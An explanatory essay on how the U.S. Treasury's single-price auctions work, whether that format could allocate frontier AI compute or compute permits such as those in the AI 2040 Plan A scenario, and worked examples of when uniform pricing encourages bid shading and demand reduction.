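# Uniform-Price Treasury Auctions as a Model for Allocating Frontier Compute, and Whether They Encourage Truthful Bidding

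## How the Treasury sells debt at a single price

A uniform-price auction sells many identical units, and every winner pays the same price per unit. The United States Treasury sells its debt this way. Bidders submit sealed bids, and all the winners pay the lowest price among the bids that the Treasury accepts. The same format could in principle allocate frontier compute, the advanced AI chips (or time on them) that companies need to train and run the most capable AI models. Whether it would suit that purpose, and whether companies would bid what the compute is worth to them, depends partly on the details of the auction's rules.

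The Treasury borrows by selling bills that mature within a year, notes that mature in two to ten years, and bonds that mature later. It has sold all of its marketable securities in single-price auctions since November 1998, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Auction Rules & Process FAQs*. Earlier in the 1990s, most of its sales used pay-as-bid auctions, in which each winner pays its own bid.

### From announcement to award

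The U.S. Treasury first announces what it will sell, how much, and when bidding closes. Its *Treasury Offering Announcement* of 18 June 2026, for example, offered $69 billion of two-year notes for auction on 23 June, with a minimum bid of $100.

Bidders then choose between two kinds of bid. A noncompetitive bidder names only an amount and accepts whatever yield the auction produces. Most individual investors do this, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FAQs about Auctions*. A competitive bidder names an amount and the yield it wants, to three decimal places, and may submit several bids at different yields. These bids form its bid schedule, a list of how much it would buy at each price. No bidder may use both kinds of bid in the same auction. For notes and bonds, noncompetitive bidding usually closes at noon and competitive bidding at 1 p.m.

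The Treasury first fills all noncompetitive bids in full. It then accepts competitive bids from the lowest yield upward until it has sold the whole offering. The yield at which it stops is called the "high yield" or "stop-out" yield. Bids at that yield usually exceed the amount left to sell, so the Treasury fills the same percentage of each one. Every winning bidder, including noncompetitive bidders, pays the price that corresponds to the stop-out yield.

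Accepting the lowest yields first means accepting the highest prices first, as in auctions where the highest bid wins, because yield and price move in opposite directions. A Treasury security makes fixed payments, and its yield is the annual return a buyer earns on the price paid. Suppose a security pays $100 in a year. A buyer who pays $96 gains $4, a yield of about 4.17 percent, while a buyer who pays $95 gains $5, a yield of about 5.26 percent. The "highest accepted yield" is therefore the same bid as the "lowest accepted price".

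The same thing happens with real notes. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026) for 12 May record the sale of a ten-year note at a yield of 4.468 percent and a price of $99.256552 per $100 of face value. On 10 June the U.S. Treasury sold more of that note at 4.538 percent, and the price was $98.703094. A rise of 0.07 percentage points in the yield took about 55 cents off the price. (The June buyers also paid a little extra for interest that had built up since May.)

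The Treasury sets the interest rate on a new note or bond after the bidding, in steps of one-eighth of a percentage point. It picks the rate that brings the price closest to $100 without going over, so the prices in the results tend to fall just short of $100. The choice of rate does not affect who wins.

### One small auction, priced two ways

Jou-Penchev, Hawkins and Allsbrooks (2024) work through a sample auction of $10 billion in *Treasury's Auction Rules*, a set of slides for a Treasury workshop. The first three columns below are theirs. The last two add prices, assuming for simplicity that the security makes a single payment of $100 after one year.

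| Yield bid | Amount bid ($bn) | Amount awarded ($bn) | Price paid, single-price | Price paid, pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompetitive | 2.0 | 2.0 | $99.3789 | $99.3804 |
| 0.621% | 0.5 | 0.5 | $99.3789 | $99.3828 |
| 0.622% | 0.5 | 0.5 | $99.3789 | $99.3818 |
| 0.623% | 3.0 | 3.0 | $99.3789 | $99.3809 |
| 0.624% | 3.0 | 3.0 | $99.3789 | $99.3799 |
| 0.625% | 2.5 | 1.0 | $99.3789 | $99.3789 |
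| 0.626% and up | 20.0 | 0 | – | – |

The noncompetitive bids take $2 billion. The bids from 0.621 to 0.624 percent take another $7 billion, which leaves $1 billion to sell. Bidders at 0.625 percent asked for $2.5 billion, so each gets 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 percent, of what it asked for. A firm that bid for $500 million at that yield gets $200 million. The $20 billion of bids at higher yields get nothing.

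The pay-as-bid column follows the rules for "multiple-price" auctions that remain in the Treasury's regulation on awards, as reproduced by FindLaw. Each competitive winner pays the price for its own yield, and noncompetitive bidders pay the price for the weighted average of the accepted competitive yields, here about 0.6234 percent. With these bids, pay-as-bid pricing would raise roughly $154,000 more on the $10 billion than a single price would.

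The $154,000 comparison assumes that firms would submit the same bids under either payment rule, so it doesn't show how much money the Treasury gives away. Bidders know the rule before they bid. A firm that bids 0.621 percent under single-price rules can expect to receive the stop-out yield, whatever it turns out to be. Under pay-as-bid rules, the same bid would earn only 0.621 percent, so the firm would have good reason to bid closer to the stop-out yield it expected.

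### The two-year note of 23 June 2026

In the sale announced on 18 June, for example, bidders asked for $182.4 billion of notes and the U.S. Treasury awarded $69.0 billion, a bid-to-cover ratio (the amount bid divided by the amount awarded) of 2.64. The Treasury filled in full the bids from noncompetitive bidders, for $759 million, and from foreign official accounts, for a further $205 million. That left about $68.0 billion for the competitive bidders, who had asked for $181.4 billion. The Federal Reserve's portfolio, listed in the results as SOMA (System Open Market Account), took another $10.3 billion. The Treasury issued those notes on top of the $69.0 billion, so they did not reduce the amount available to other bidders.

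The high yield was 4.189 percent. Bidders that had asked for a lower yield got their full amount, and those that had asked for exactly 4.189 percent got 5.66 percent of the amount they wanted. All of them paid the same price, $99.878432 per $100 of face value. The Treasury set the note's interest rate at 4-1/8 percent because the next step up, 4-1/4 percent, would have pushed the price above $100.

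The results also include two figures that indicate how widely the winning bids were spread. Half of the accepted competitive money was bid at or below the median yield of 4.138 percent, and 5 percent at or below the "low yield" of 4.080 percent. Under pay-as-bid rules with unchanged bids, a winner at the median would have paid about $99.975, or about $97,000 more per $100 million of notes. A winner at the low yield would have paid about $207,000 more. These sums are small relative to the purchase. Treasury bidders mostly agree on what a two-year note is worth because they can see the market price of very similar securities until they bid.

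The percentage awarded at the high yield varies widely from sale to sale. The U.S. Treasury filled 86.81 percent of the bids at the high yield in the five-year note auction one day later, but only 1.20 percent in a sale of 30-year bonds on 12 February. The percentage is a poor guide to demand because it depends on the amount bid at the one yield where the offering runs out.

The breakdown by type of bidder is more informative. Primary dealers are securities firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and CME Group's *US: 2-Yr Note Announcement* describes them as "authorized and obligated" to bid competitively at Treasury auctions. On 23 June they bid for $98.8 billion, more than half of all competitive bids, and won $7.0 billion, about 7 percent of what they asked for. Direct bidders, other institutions bidding for their own account, won 82 percent. Indirect bidders,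 customers bidding through a dealer or another firm, won 70 percent. Without the dealers' bids, the ratio of 2.64 would fall to about 1.21. Much of the apparent demand therefore seems to come from firms that must bid and mostly ask for yields too high to win. Their bids still matter because the Treasury would rely on them if other buyers stayed away. A sale of compute would have no such backstop unless its designer created one.

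### Limits on a single bidder

A noncompetitive bidder may buy at most $10 million in one auction. The Treasury raised this limit from $5 million effective 8 August 2022, according to its *Auction Regulations (UOC)*. Foreign official accounts have a separate limit, which in the June sale was $500 million per account and $2 billion in total.

Noncompetitive bidders accept the auction price without helping to set it, which only works while they remain a small share of the sale. In an auction of 364-day bills in July 2025, the U.S. Treasury reported $1.2 billion of noncompetitive bids against an offering of $50 billion. Under the regulation, if noncompetitive bids would absorb most of an offering, the Treasury still accepts enough competitive bids to arrive at a fair yield.

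The Treasury disregards any amount above 35 percent of the offering that a competitive bidder asks for at a single yield. It also caps the bidder's total award at 35 percent, which was $24.15 billion on 23 June, to keep one buyer from cornering an issue. The Treasury subtracts the bidder's "net long position" from this cap. That position is made up of the bidder's holdings of the same security and its contracts to receive more of it. In an example from Jou-Penchev and colleagues, the offering is $20 billion, so the cap is $7 billion, and a bidder with a net long position of $2 billion can win no more than $5 billion.

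How well a cap of this kind works depends on how a bidder is defined. The Treasury may treat several legally separate entities as one bidder. It may also recognize a division of a large company as a separate bidder if the division makes its own decisions, keeps its own records and exchanges no bidding information with the rest of the company. The 35 percent limit is also loose when there are few bidders. Three bidders at the cap could take an entire offering, which hardly matters in a market with as many buyers as the Treasury's but could matter a lot in one with five or six.

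### The name, and some terms for what bidders do

The Treasury calls its format "single-price" or "uniform-price". People in finance often call it a "Dutch auction", which causes confusion because auction theorists use that term for a different format. In their version, named after the Dutch flower markets, the auctioneer starts at a high price and lowers it until someone agrees to buy. Each buyer pays the price they accepted, so if the auctioneer has many units and keeps lowering the price, early buyers pay more than late ones. This is the payment rule of a pay-as-bid sale, whereas everyone who buys in a single-price auction pays the same price. Anyone who comes across a plan to sell something "by Dutch auction" needs to check which meaning applies.

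The Treasury's regulation uses the term "multiple-price" for pay-as-bid auctions, and economists often call them "discriminatory" because the seller charges different buyers different prices for the same thing.

Truthful bidding means bidding, for each unit, what that unit is worth to the bidder. Bid shading means bidding less than that to pay less. Treasury bids come as yields, so a bidder that shades asks for a higher yield than the lowest it would accept. If a firm would buy two-year notes at 4.10 percent but asks for 4.15, it has shaded its bid by 0.05 percentage points. It will get a better return if that bid helps set the price, but it will get no notes if the highest accepted yield is 4.12 percent. Whether single-price rules give bidders a reason to shade depends on how much each wants to buy and on which bid sets the price.

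That last rule has two versions. The Treasury uses lowest-accepted-bid pricing, in which the last winning bid sets the price for everyone. Much of the theory assumes highest-losing-bid pricing, in which the best losing bid sets it. In a Treasury auction the two usually give the same price. On 23 June the bidders at 4.189 percent got only 5.66 percent of what they asked for, so the last winning bid and the best losing bid were both at that yield. Even when the bids at the stop-out yield exactly use up the offering, the next bid is likely to be very close. A difference of 0.001 percentage points in yield changes the price of $100 million of two-year notes by about $1,900.

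The gap between the lowest winning bid and the highest losing bid can be wide when there are few bidders and large units. Suppose a seller has three identical blocks of time on AI chips, and four developers want one block each. They bid $10 million, $9 million, $6 million and $4 million. Under the Treasury's rule all three winners pay $6 million, so the developer that bid $6 million has set its own price. If it had bid $5 million, it would still have won, and all three winners would have paid $1 million less. Under highest-losing-bid pricing all three pay $4 million, and the third developer pays that amount whether it bids $5 million or $6 million.

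## How AI developers get compute now, and proposals to auction it

Real compute is less uniform than the three identical blocks in that example. A seller could auction the chips themselves, time on them, or permits to build or use them. Developers now get most of their compute through private deals. A few companies have tried to set up auctions for computing time, and a group of AI forecasters has proposed selling permits to the highest bidder.

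### Chips, computing time and permits

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) values one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at $30,000, while Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a figure of $40,000. The buyer also needs a building, power, cooling and a fast network to connect the chips. The buyer keeps the chips, but they lose value as better ones come out. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30 percent a year, so the same performance would cost about a third as much after three years. A company bidding for chips therefore has to guess what later chips will cost.

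Sellers usually price computing time by the GPU-hour, which is one hour on one graphics processing unit, such as an H100. Ten thousand GPU-hours could mean 10,000 chips for an hour or one chip for almost 14 months. The two aren't interchangeable for a developer training a large model, which needs thousands of closely connected chips at once for weeks. Timing matters too, because a developer that needs an hour in December can't use one in August. Hours on the same cluster in the same week may be similar enough to sell at one price, but a sale that covers many weeks and sites amounts to many separate sales.

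A compute permit gives its holder the right to build, own or use a stated amount of computing power, and the total number of permits is limited. It doesn't come with a chip. The issuer can make all permits identical, for example by defining one permit as the right to own computing power equal to one H100. Because they can be identical, permits are the closest match to Treasury notes.

The prices of these goods depend on one another. Eric Drexler and Mark Miller described part of the connection in *Incentive Engineering* (1988), an early proposal to auction each slice of a processor's time to the highest-bidding program. Programs with urgent tasks would bid more, so the price would vary from moment to moment. Its long-run average would still follow the cost of adding processors, because owners would buy more machines when processor time was expensive and sell some when it was cheap.

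A cap on compute breaks that connection, since owners can't freely add machines when machine time is expensive. Suppose a developer expects a chip to earn $50,000 over its life, after running costs, and the chip costs $30,000. The developer would pay up to $20,000 for a permit. If the chip maker raised its price to $40,000, the permit would be worth only $10,000. A government selling permits would be competing with chip makers for the same money, and the bids would depend on chip prices as well as on what developers could do with the compute.

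### How developers get compute today

Developers build their own data centers or sign contracts, often for several years, with companies that have built them. When orders for chips exceed supply, the chip makers decide whose orders to fill first.

In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to use all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, according to aequai's *ai evidence operations book* (2026), a digest of AI news. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. SpaceX owns a rival AI developer. Anthropic also has arrangements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Fluidstack. If SpaceX had auctioned the site under the Treasury's 35 percent limit, no bidder could have won more than about 77,000 of the 220,000 chips.

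Anthropic announced at the same time that it would stop lowering usage limits at peak hours for subscribers to Claude Code, its programming tool. It also raised the limits for customers who connect their own software to its Opus models. The company had evidently been limiting use that its customers wanted, which is good evidence that a leading developer was short of compute in the spring of 2026. But usage limits can't reliably show what an extra chip was worth, because a limit, unlike a bid, has no dollar figure.

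This shortage arose while supply was growing quickly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computing power devoted to frontier models doubles every six months. A developer keeping pace would need four times as much compute after a year.

New data centers almost never open with capacity left for organizations that can't pay a lot or commit for a long time, such as university labs, according to Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*. Long contracts help owners finance the buildings, so an auctioneer selling time by the week would have to find someone else to bear the risk of idle machines.

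Rental prices are another sign of scarcity, though a weak one. Computable's *Buy and sell GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026), a startup's sales page, offers customers a fixed price for future months "in case another H100 40% rate jump happens". The company benefits when customers worry about price rises, and the page gives no date for the earlier jump. The rise is still a little surprising, because the H100 dates from 2022 and older chips normally get cheaper.

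Even an accurate rental price would cover only capacity that isn't under long-term contract. If that is a small share of the total, a modest rise in demand could push rents up sharply while a developer with a five-year contract paid the same as before. Rents could also fall because one developer had sublet capacity it didn't need that month, even if the industry's demand for compute over the next few years hadn't changed. An auctioneer would need to know what developers would pay for large blocks over long periods, and short-term rents are at best a rough guide to that.

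Governments also affect who gets chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Bornstein and Bedi argue that the shortage pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find ways to train and run models with less compute. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration introduced rules as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. The rules require chip makers to check who their customers are, obtain proof that those customers check theirs, and have an outside laboratory test the chips. Almost anyone with $100 can buy a Treasury note, but an auction of frontier chips would presumably have to be limited to approved bidders.

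### Attempts to create a market for computing time

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, treats compute mainly as a problem of access for smaller buyers. It proposes that the government help "accelerate the maturation of a healthy financial market for compute" and cites spot and forward markets for commodities as a model. A spot market sells goods for immediate delivery, and a forward market sets a price now for later delivery. One goal is to help startups and universities get computing time, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Market sources told MeriTalk that week that no such market existed.

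The plan does not specify an auction format or how the largest developers should share scarce chips. Interconnect called the mechanism "a black box" and guessed that agencies might pool capacity from several cloud companies and offer it to university labs at a reduced price, which would be closer to a subsidy than an auction.

OneChronos, a company that runs automated auctions for financial trading, announced a partnership that month with Auctionomics, an auction-design firm co-founded by the economist Paul Milgrom. They planned a tradable market for GPU time. Existing spot markets often only divide up one supplier's capacity or rely on a broker, according to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*. Customers can get machines with the wrong storage or network for the job, and some sign a contract and then lose the chips to someone who offers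 more.

The partners propose a combinatorial auction, in which bidders can ask for a package of items and say which substitutes they would accept. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes a bidder that cares a lot about uninterrupted time. Another bidder might let someone with a short, urgent job interrupt its work. AI agents would turn a goal written in ordinary English into a detailed bid.

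A Treasury bidder can't express any of this, because a bid contains only an amount and a yield. A buyer that asks for $500 million of notes and gets $200 million has a smaller investment that works just as well, but a developer that asks for 10,000 chips for six weeks and gets 4,000 may be unable to train the model it planned. Package bids deal with this problem, but the designers still have to decide what the winners pay. Both articles describe a market that its founders were still building, so they are better evidence of the design than of any trading.

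In July 2026, Computable invited bids for a cluster of H100 nodes (servers that usually hold eight chips each), offered by the week from August to January. Bidders submitted a number of nodes, a choice of weeks and a price, and bidding was due to close on 31 July. The auction was pay-as-bid, so the offer shows that a seller can run a sealed auction for computing time without charging all winners the same price.

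Under Computable's rules, the earlier of two equal bids would win, whereas tied bidders in a Treasury auction share what is left. Sharing does little harm with notes, but two companies that each got half a cluster might both be unable to run their jobs. Computable also promised to quote a price at which it would buy back unused time. The higher that price, the less a bidder would lose by buying too many hours.

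Computable planned to publish "every clearing price" afterward. In a pay-as-bid sale, this presumably meant the lowest winning bid for each week. The sales page dates from before bidding closed, so it doesn't show how much time Computable sold or at what price.

The auction was also far too small to supply a frontier developer. The company suggested, for example, buying two nodes for the last two weeks of October. At eight chips a node, that is about 5,400 GPU-hours, or roughly what Colossus 1 provides in a minute and a half. Prices from such a sale might help a startup plan its budget, but they would be weak evidence of how Anthropic or OpenAI would bid for a whole data center.

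### Plan A's tradable permits

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposes that governments sell permits to build compute. This is part of Plan A, a scenario in which a 2029 agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, until 2040. The six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, call the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like it happening.

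Under the plan, countries restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the production of robots and compute. Companies need permits for what they build, and these are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded" (quoted in Growiec and colleagues' survey). This is the only sale of compute permits in the survey, which also covers taxes on compute, robots and AI output. The survey is about redistributing income, however, so it may omit permit schemes with other aims.

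In the scenario, the cap lets production grow fourfold a year, about as fast as compute for frontier models has grown recently. By 2032 the American cap reaches 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s. Demand grows even faster, so permits become a major expense, at about $200,000 per robot. None of these figures comes from actual bidding.

"Sold to the highest bidder" is almost a complete rule for selling a single painting, but with billions of identical permits it means only that the highest bids win. That is true of a Treasury auction, a pay-as-bid auction, and a Vickrey auction, in which each winner pays the value the other bidders lose because of its purchase. The phrase also leaves open how much one company may buy and how often sales take place. Plan A could use the Treasury format, but the passage doesn't specify it.

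The choice would matter because the permits are supposed to raise trillions of dollars. The US government would pay most of the fees to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. The dividend would start at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035. With about 270 million adults, the first payment would cost about $12 trillion. If compute permits alone had to cover it, they would need to raise about $2,400 for each of the 5 billion H100-equivalents under the cap. But robot permits could raise as much as $16 trillion at the scenario's price, so the dividend is a poor guide to the price of a compute permit.

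When permit revenue funds a public dividend, a company that shades its bids saves money at the public's expense. If bidders lowered all permit prices by 10 percent and the dividend fell in proportion, each adult would lose $4,500 in 2032.

Growiec and colleagues treat the plan as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In their model, the plan reduces income inequality but leaves ownership of the machines as concentrated as before. They think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies must buy them before they build. A tax and a cap work differently when demand is uncertain. Under a tax, the government sets the price and companies choose how much to build, whereas under a cap the government sets the amount and needs an auction or some other method to decide who gets it.

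Under Plan A, companies may trade permits freely, but according to Astral Codex Ten, they would have to register with the government to buy AI chips and get its permission to resell them. A developer that had bought too much could therefore sell its spare permits right away, but might have to wait for approval to sell chips it had already installed.

Enforcement may be manageable because, according to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the compute used for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. A shortage of bidders is a bigger concern for an auction. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. That averages two or three such companies per country. If each country sold its own permits, a national auction might have very few large bidders, unless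 cloud companies and others joined in or governments let foreign developers bid.

### Proposals that allocate compute without an auction

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system that begins with free allowances. Each year a governing body would give large AI companies an allowance of electric power for inference (running finished models for customers). Training would be exempt, because they think a cap on all computation would be unrealistic and bad for research. They reject selling the allowances because companies might move to countries where they wouldn't have to pay. They call this "AI leakage", and it is similar to carbon leakage in emissions trading.

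A company's power allowance is A = O × B × C, where O is the amount of computation the company performs, B is a benchmark for how much power each unit of computation should need, and C is an adjustment that regulators can leave at 1. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation, and C is 1. Each company receives 100 units of power. If the first needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, it has 20 left over to sell. If the second needs 1.25, it has to buy another 25 or cut its computation to 80.

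Bornstein and Bedi prove that, in their model, companies use less computation under this system than without it. Each company weighs the diminishing benefit of more computation against a running cost of *a* per operation. Without the system, the best amount to use is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where k governs how quickly the benefit diminishes. When the company can also trade allowances at a price of *b*, the best amount is (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If k = 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.

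The size of the free allowance does not appear in the second formula. Using an allowance means giving up the chance to sell it, so a company that got it for free has the same reason to economize as one that bought it. In this model, giving allowances away changes who ends up with the money but not how much computation each company performs.

The proof is less convincing as a guide to frontier compute. It assumes a set price for allowances that no company can influence, which is doubtful if a handful of developers do most of the trading. It also covers a single year with a fixed allowance. Over several years, a company could qualify for a larger allowance by performing more computation, so it would have a reason to use more now. Because O has no upper limit, the total allowance can grow with the industry. The scheme rewards efficiency, but it would not hold compute at a chosen level, which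 Plan A's cap is meant to do.

The AI Futures Project has also suggested rules for the United States alone that do not involve selling permits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in August, makes tentative proposals. One would require a company to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety work whose code and results it publishes. That would leave 5 percent for everything else, including secret research on more capable models. Outside auditors would check these percentages.

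*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offered a more definite version in November. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and auditors would verify the reports. From January 2027, companies could use at most 15 percent of their compute for research on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

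These rules limit what a company does with its compute but not how much it buys. They would still affect its bids in an auction. Under a 15 percent limit, a developer that buys 100 more chips can use only 15 more for capabilities research. Each chip is then worth less for that purpose, but the developer needs more chips to do the same research, so its total demand could rise or fall. The audits could also help a government that sold permits to use compute for training, rather than permits to own chips, because it would need some way to check what the chips were doing.

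### The schemes compared

None of these markets or proposals uses the Treasury format. Plan A comes closest because it would sell large numbers of similar permits to the highest bidders, but it would still need a payment rule. In the table, "not specified" means not specified in the permit passage quoted above.

| Arrangement | What is sold or allocated | Seller or issuer | Who takes part | Pricing rule | Resale |
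|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury auction, for comparison | Government debt | US Treasury | Institutions and individuals | Single price, set by the lowest accepted bid | Yes |
| Private contract, such as Colossus 1 | Capacity at a data center | The data center's owner | The parties to the deal | Negotiated | Depends on the contract |
| OneChronos and Auctionomics | Packages of GPU time | Owners of GPU capacity | Buyers of computing time | Combinatorial auction, with payments a separate design choice | Planned as a tradable market |
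| Computable, July 2026 | H100 nodes by the week | Computable | Customers who sign up | Pay-as-bid | Buyback at a quoted price |
| Plan A | Permits to build compute or robots | Governments in the agreement | Companies that want to build | Highest bidder, payment rule not specified | Permits trade freely |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Yearly power allowances for inference | A governing body | Companies above a set level of computation | Free at first, by benchmark | Yes, and companies may save allowances |
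| Lifland and colleagues | Nothing; companies must devote set shares of their compute to certain uses | None | Frontier developers | None | No permits to resell |

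## When truthful bidding pays and when it does not

None of the schemes for selling compute uses the Treasury's format, but economists have long made the main argument for it when discussing Treasury debt. Milton Friedman proposed in 1960 that the Treasury charge every winner the same price. In August 1991, after a scandal over bidding by the securities firm Salomon Brothers, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that a bidder in such an auction has to work out only the most it would pay for each quantity. Merton Miller, also a Nobel laureate in economics, told the *New York Times* a few weeks later that a single price would stop people from shaving their bids: "You just bid what you think it's worth." Ausubel and Cramton (1998), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, quote both men and call the idea the "uniform-price auction fallacy".

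Friedman and Miller were responding to a real problem with pay-as-bid rules, which give bidders a reason to guess the lowest winning price and bid just above it. This favors firms that can afford to study the market. Under a single price, bidding high doesn't increase what a bidder pays as long as someone else's lower bid sets the price. The Treasury study *Uniform-Price Auctions* (Malvey and Archibald, 1998) cautiously concluded that bidders are "less likely to shade their bids". Miller made the stronger claim that they would have no reason to shade at all.

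The argument for truthful bidding by bidders that want a single unit doesn't carry over to bidders that want many, because one of a bidder's own losing bids may set the price it pays for the units it wins. Chari and Weber (1992) also thought the logic "likely to carry over" when they urged the Treasury, in *How the U.S. Treasury Should Auction Its Debt*, to charge all winners the highest rejected bid. They knew that theorists had worked it out only for single-unit bidders.

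### A bidder that wants one block

In the earlier sale, four developers each wanted one of three blocks, and the price under highest-losing-bid pricing was $4 million. If the third developer bid truthfully, a block was worth $6 million to it, so it gains $2 million.

That developer can't get a lower price by bidding less. Any bid above $4 million wins and costs $4 million, and a bid below $4 million loses the block. Bidding more than $6 million wouldn't help either, because it would change the result only if rivals had pushed the price above $6 million, and the developer would then pay more than the block is worth.

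None of this depends on what the other three bid, so the developer doesn't need to guess their bids. Game theorists call truthful bidding a "weakly dominant" strategy here, meaning it never does worse than another bid and sometimes does better. William Vickrey showed this in 1961 for the sale of a single item at the second-highest bid. According to Ausubel and Cramton, the result extends to many identical items if each bidder wants only one. If a bidder's only bid wins, somebody else's losing bid sets the price, and if it loses, the bidder pays nothing.

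Under the Treasury's rule, all winners pay the lowest accepted bid. Even a developer that wants only one block therefore has a reason to bid less than the block is worth to it, because its own bid might set the price. The case for truthful bidding also assumes that each developer knows what a block is worth to it. In practice developers would have to estimate this, since the value depends partly on how fast later chips get cheaper. The winners will tend to be the developers with the most optimistic estimates, a problem known as the "winner's curse", so a sensible bidder lowers its bid to allow for that.

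Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) don't count this correction as shading in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, a longer paper that kept the earlier one's title. By their definition, a bidder shades only if it bids less than the good would be worth to it once it learned that it had won. They also assume that winning a larger amount is worse news, since it suggests that rivals valued the good less. A regulator that compared a developer's bids with the developer's internal estimates might therefore see shading where there was none.

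### Four blocks and two large developers

Suppose a seller has four identical blocks. Developers A and B could each use all four, though each additional block is worth less to them than the last. Outside buyers will take any number of blocks at $60 million each. The values are in millions of dollars.

| | 1st block | 2nd block | 3rd block | 4th block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
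| Developer B | 95 | 75 | 50 | 30 |
| Outside buyers | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With truthful bids, the four highest are A's 100, 90 and 80 and B's 95, so A wins three blocks and B wins one. Under highest-losing-bid pricing, B's bid of 75 sets the price. A pays $225 million for blocks worth $270 million and gains $45 million.

If A bids for only two blocks, B's bid of 75 wins the fourth block, and the best losing bid is the outside buyers' 60. A pays $120 million for blocks worth $190 million and gains $70 million. Winning the third block would have cost A $105 million: $75 million for the block itself, plus $15 million more on each of the other two. The block is worth only $80 million to A, so A is $25 million better off bidding for just two, a tactic economists call demand reduction.

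The seller's revenue falls from $300 million to $240 million. Of that $60 million, A gains $25 million and B gains $30 million without doing anything. The other $5 million is lost because a block worth $80 million to A has gone to B, which values it at $75 million.

Neither developer would then want to change its bids. To win a third block, A would have to outbid B's 75, which would bring its gain back to $45 million. With only one block, A would gain $40 million. B gains $50 million from two blocks at $60 million each, and would gain only $35 million from one. To win three, B would have to outbid A's 90 and pay $270 million for blocks worth $220 million. Neither can push the price below $60 million while the outside buyers are there. Game theorists call such a set of bids an equilibrium.

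B also had a reason not to bid truthfully, because its own losing bid of $75 million set the price of the one block it won. If B bids for one block and A bids for three, the price is again $60 million. A gains $90 million and B gains $35 million, and neither can gain more by changing only its own bids. The blocks go to the developers that value them most, but the seller still gets only $240 million. Each developer would rather the other bid for fewer blocks, and their values alone don't determine which of them will.

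Under the Treasury's rule, A has an even clearer reason to shade. With truthful bids, A's third bid of 80 is the lowest accepted bid, so A sets the price of all three of its blocks and gains only $30 million. If A cuts that bid to 76, it still beats B's 75, and its gain rises to $42 million. A wouldn't need to know B's bid exactly. If it cut its bid to 74, it would lose the third block but pay $75 million each for the other two, and its gain of $40 million would still be more than it gets by bidding truthfully.

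| Pricing rule and bids | Blocks won (A, B) | Price | A's gain | B's gain | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest losing bid; both truthful | 3, 1 | 75 | 45 | 20 | 300 |
| Highest losing bid; A bids for two | 2, 2 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 240 |
| Highest losing bid; A bids for three, B for one | 3, 1 | 60 | 90 | 35 | 240 |
| Lowest accepted bid; both truthful | 3, 1 | 80 | 30 | 15 | 320 |
| Lowest accepted bid; A cuts its third bid to 76 | 3, 1 | 76 | 42 | 19 | 304 |

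The $20 million difference between the two truthful rows depends on developers bidding truthfully under both rules. The Treasury's rule gives A a reason not to, so the difference does not justify preferring that rule.

### Shading without knowing the rival's bids

A real developer would not know its rival's values, and this uncertainty can make its bids less truthful, as an example from Ausubel and colleagues shows. Two bidders compete for two units under highest-losing-bid pricing. Each bidder values both units equally, and its rival knows only that this value is between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely.

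Suppose the rival bids its true value for one unit and nothing for the other. A bidder that values each unit at $80 considers raising its second bid from $40 to $41. There is a 1 percent chance that the rival's value lies between those amounts, in which case the raise wins the bidder a second unit and a gain of about $40. That gain is worth about 40 cents on average. But there is about a 60 percent chance that the rival's value is higher than $41. The bidder then wins only one unit, and its own second bid sets the price, so the raise costs it a dollar, or about 60 cents on average.

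The same is true at any starting point. If the bidder's value is v and its second bid is b, each extra dollar brings an average benefit of (v − b)/100 and an average cost of (100 − b)/100. The cost is larger whenever v is below 100, so the best second bid is zero. The best first bid is still $80, because a bidder's first bid can set the price only when the bidder wins nothing. (If both bidders reason this way the price is zero, an extreme case of what a few large buyers can do to a uniform-price auction.)

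Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) had already found this pattern of truthful first bids and shaded second bids. Ausubel and Cramton extend it to larger purchases. A bidder shades more on each additional unit because a lower clearing price would save it money on more units.

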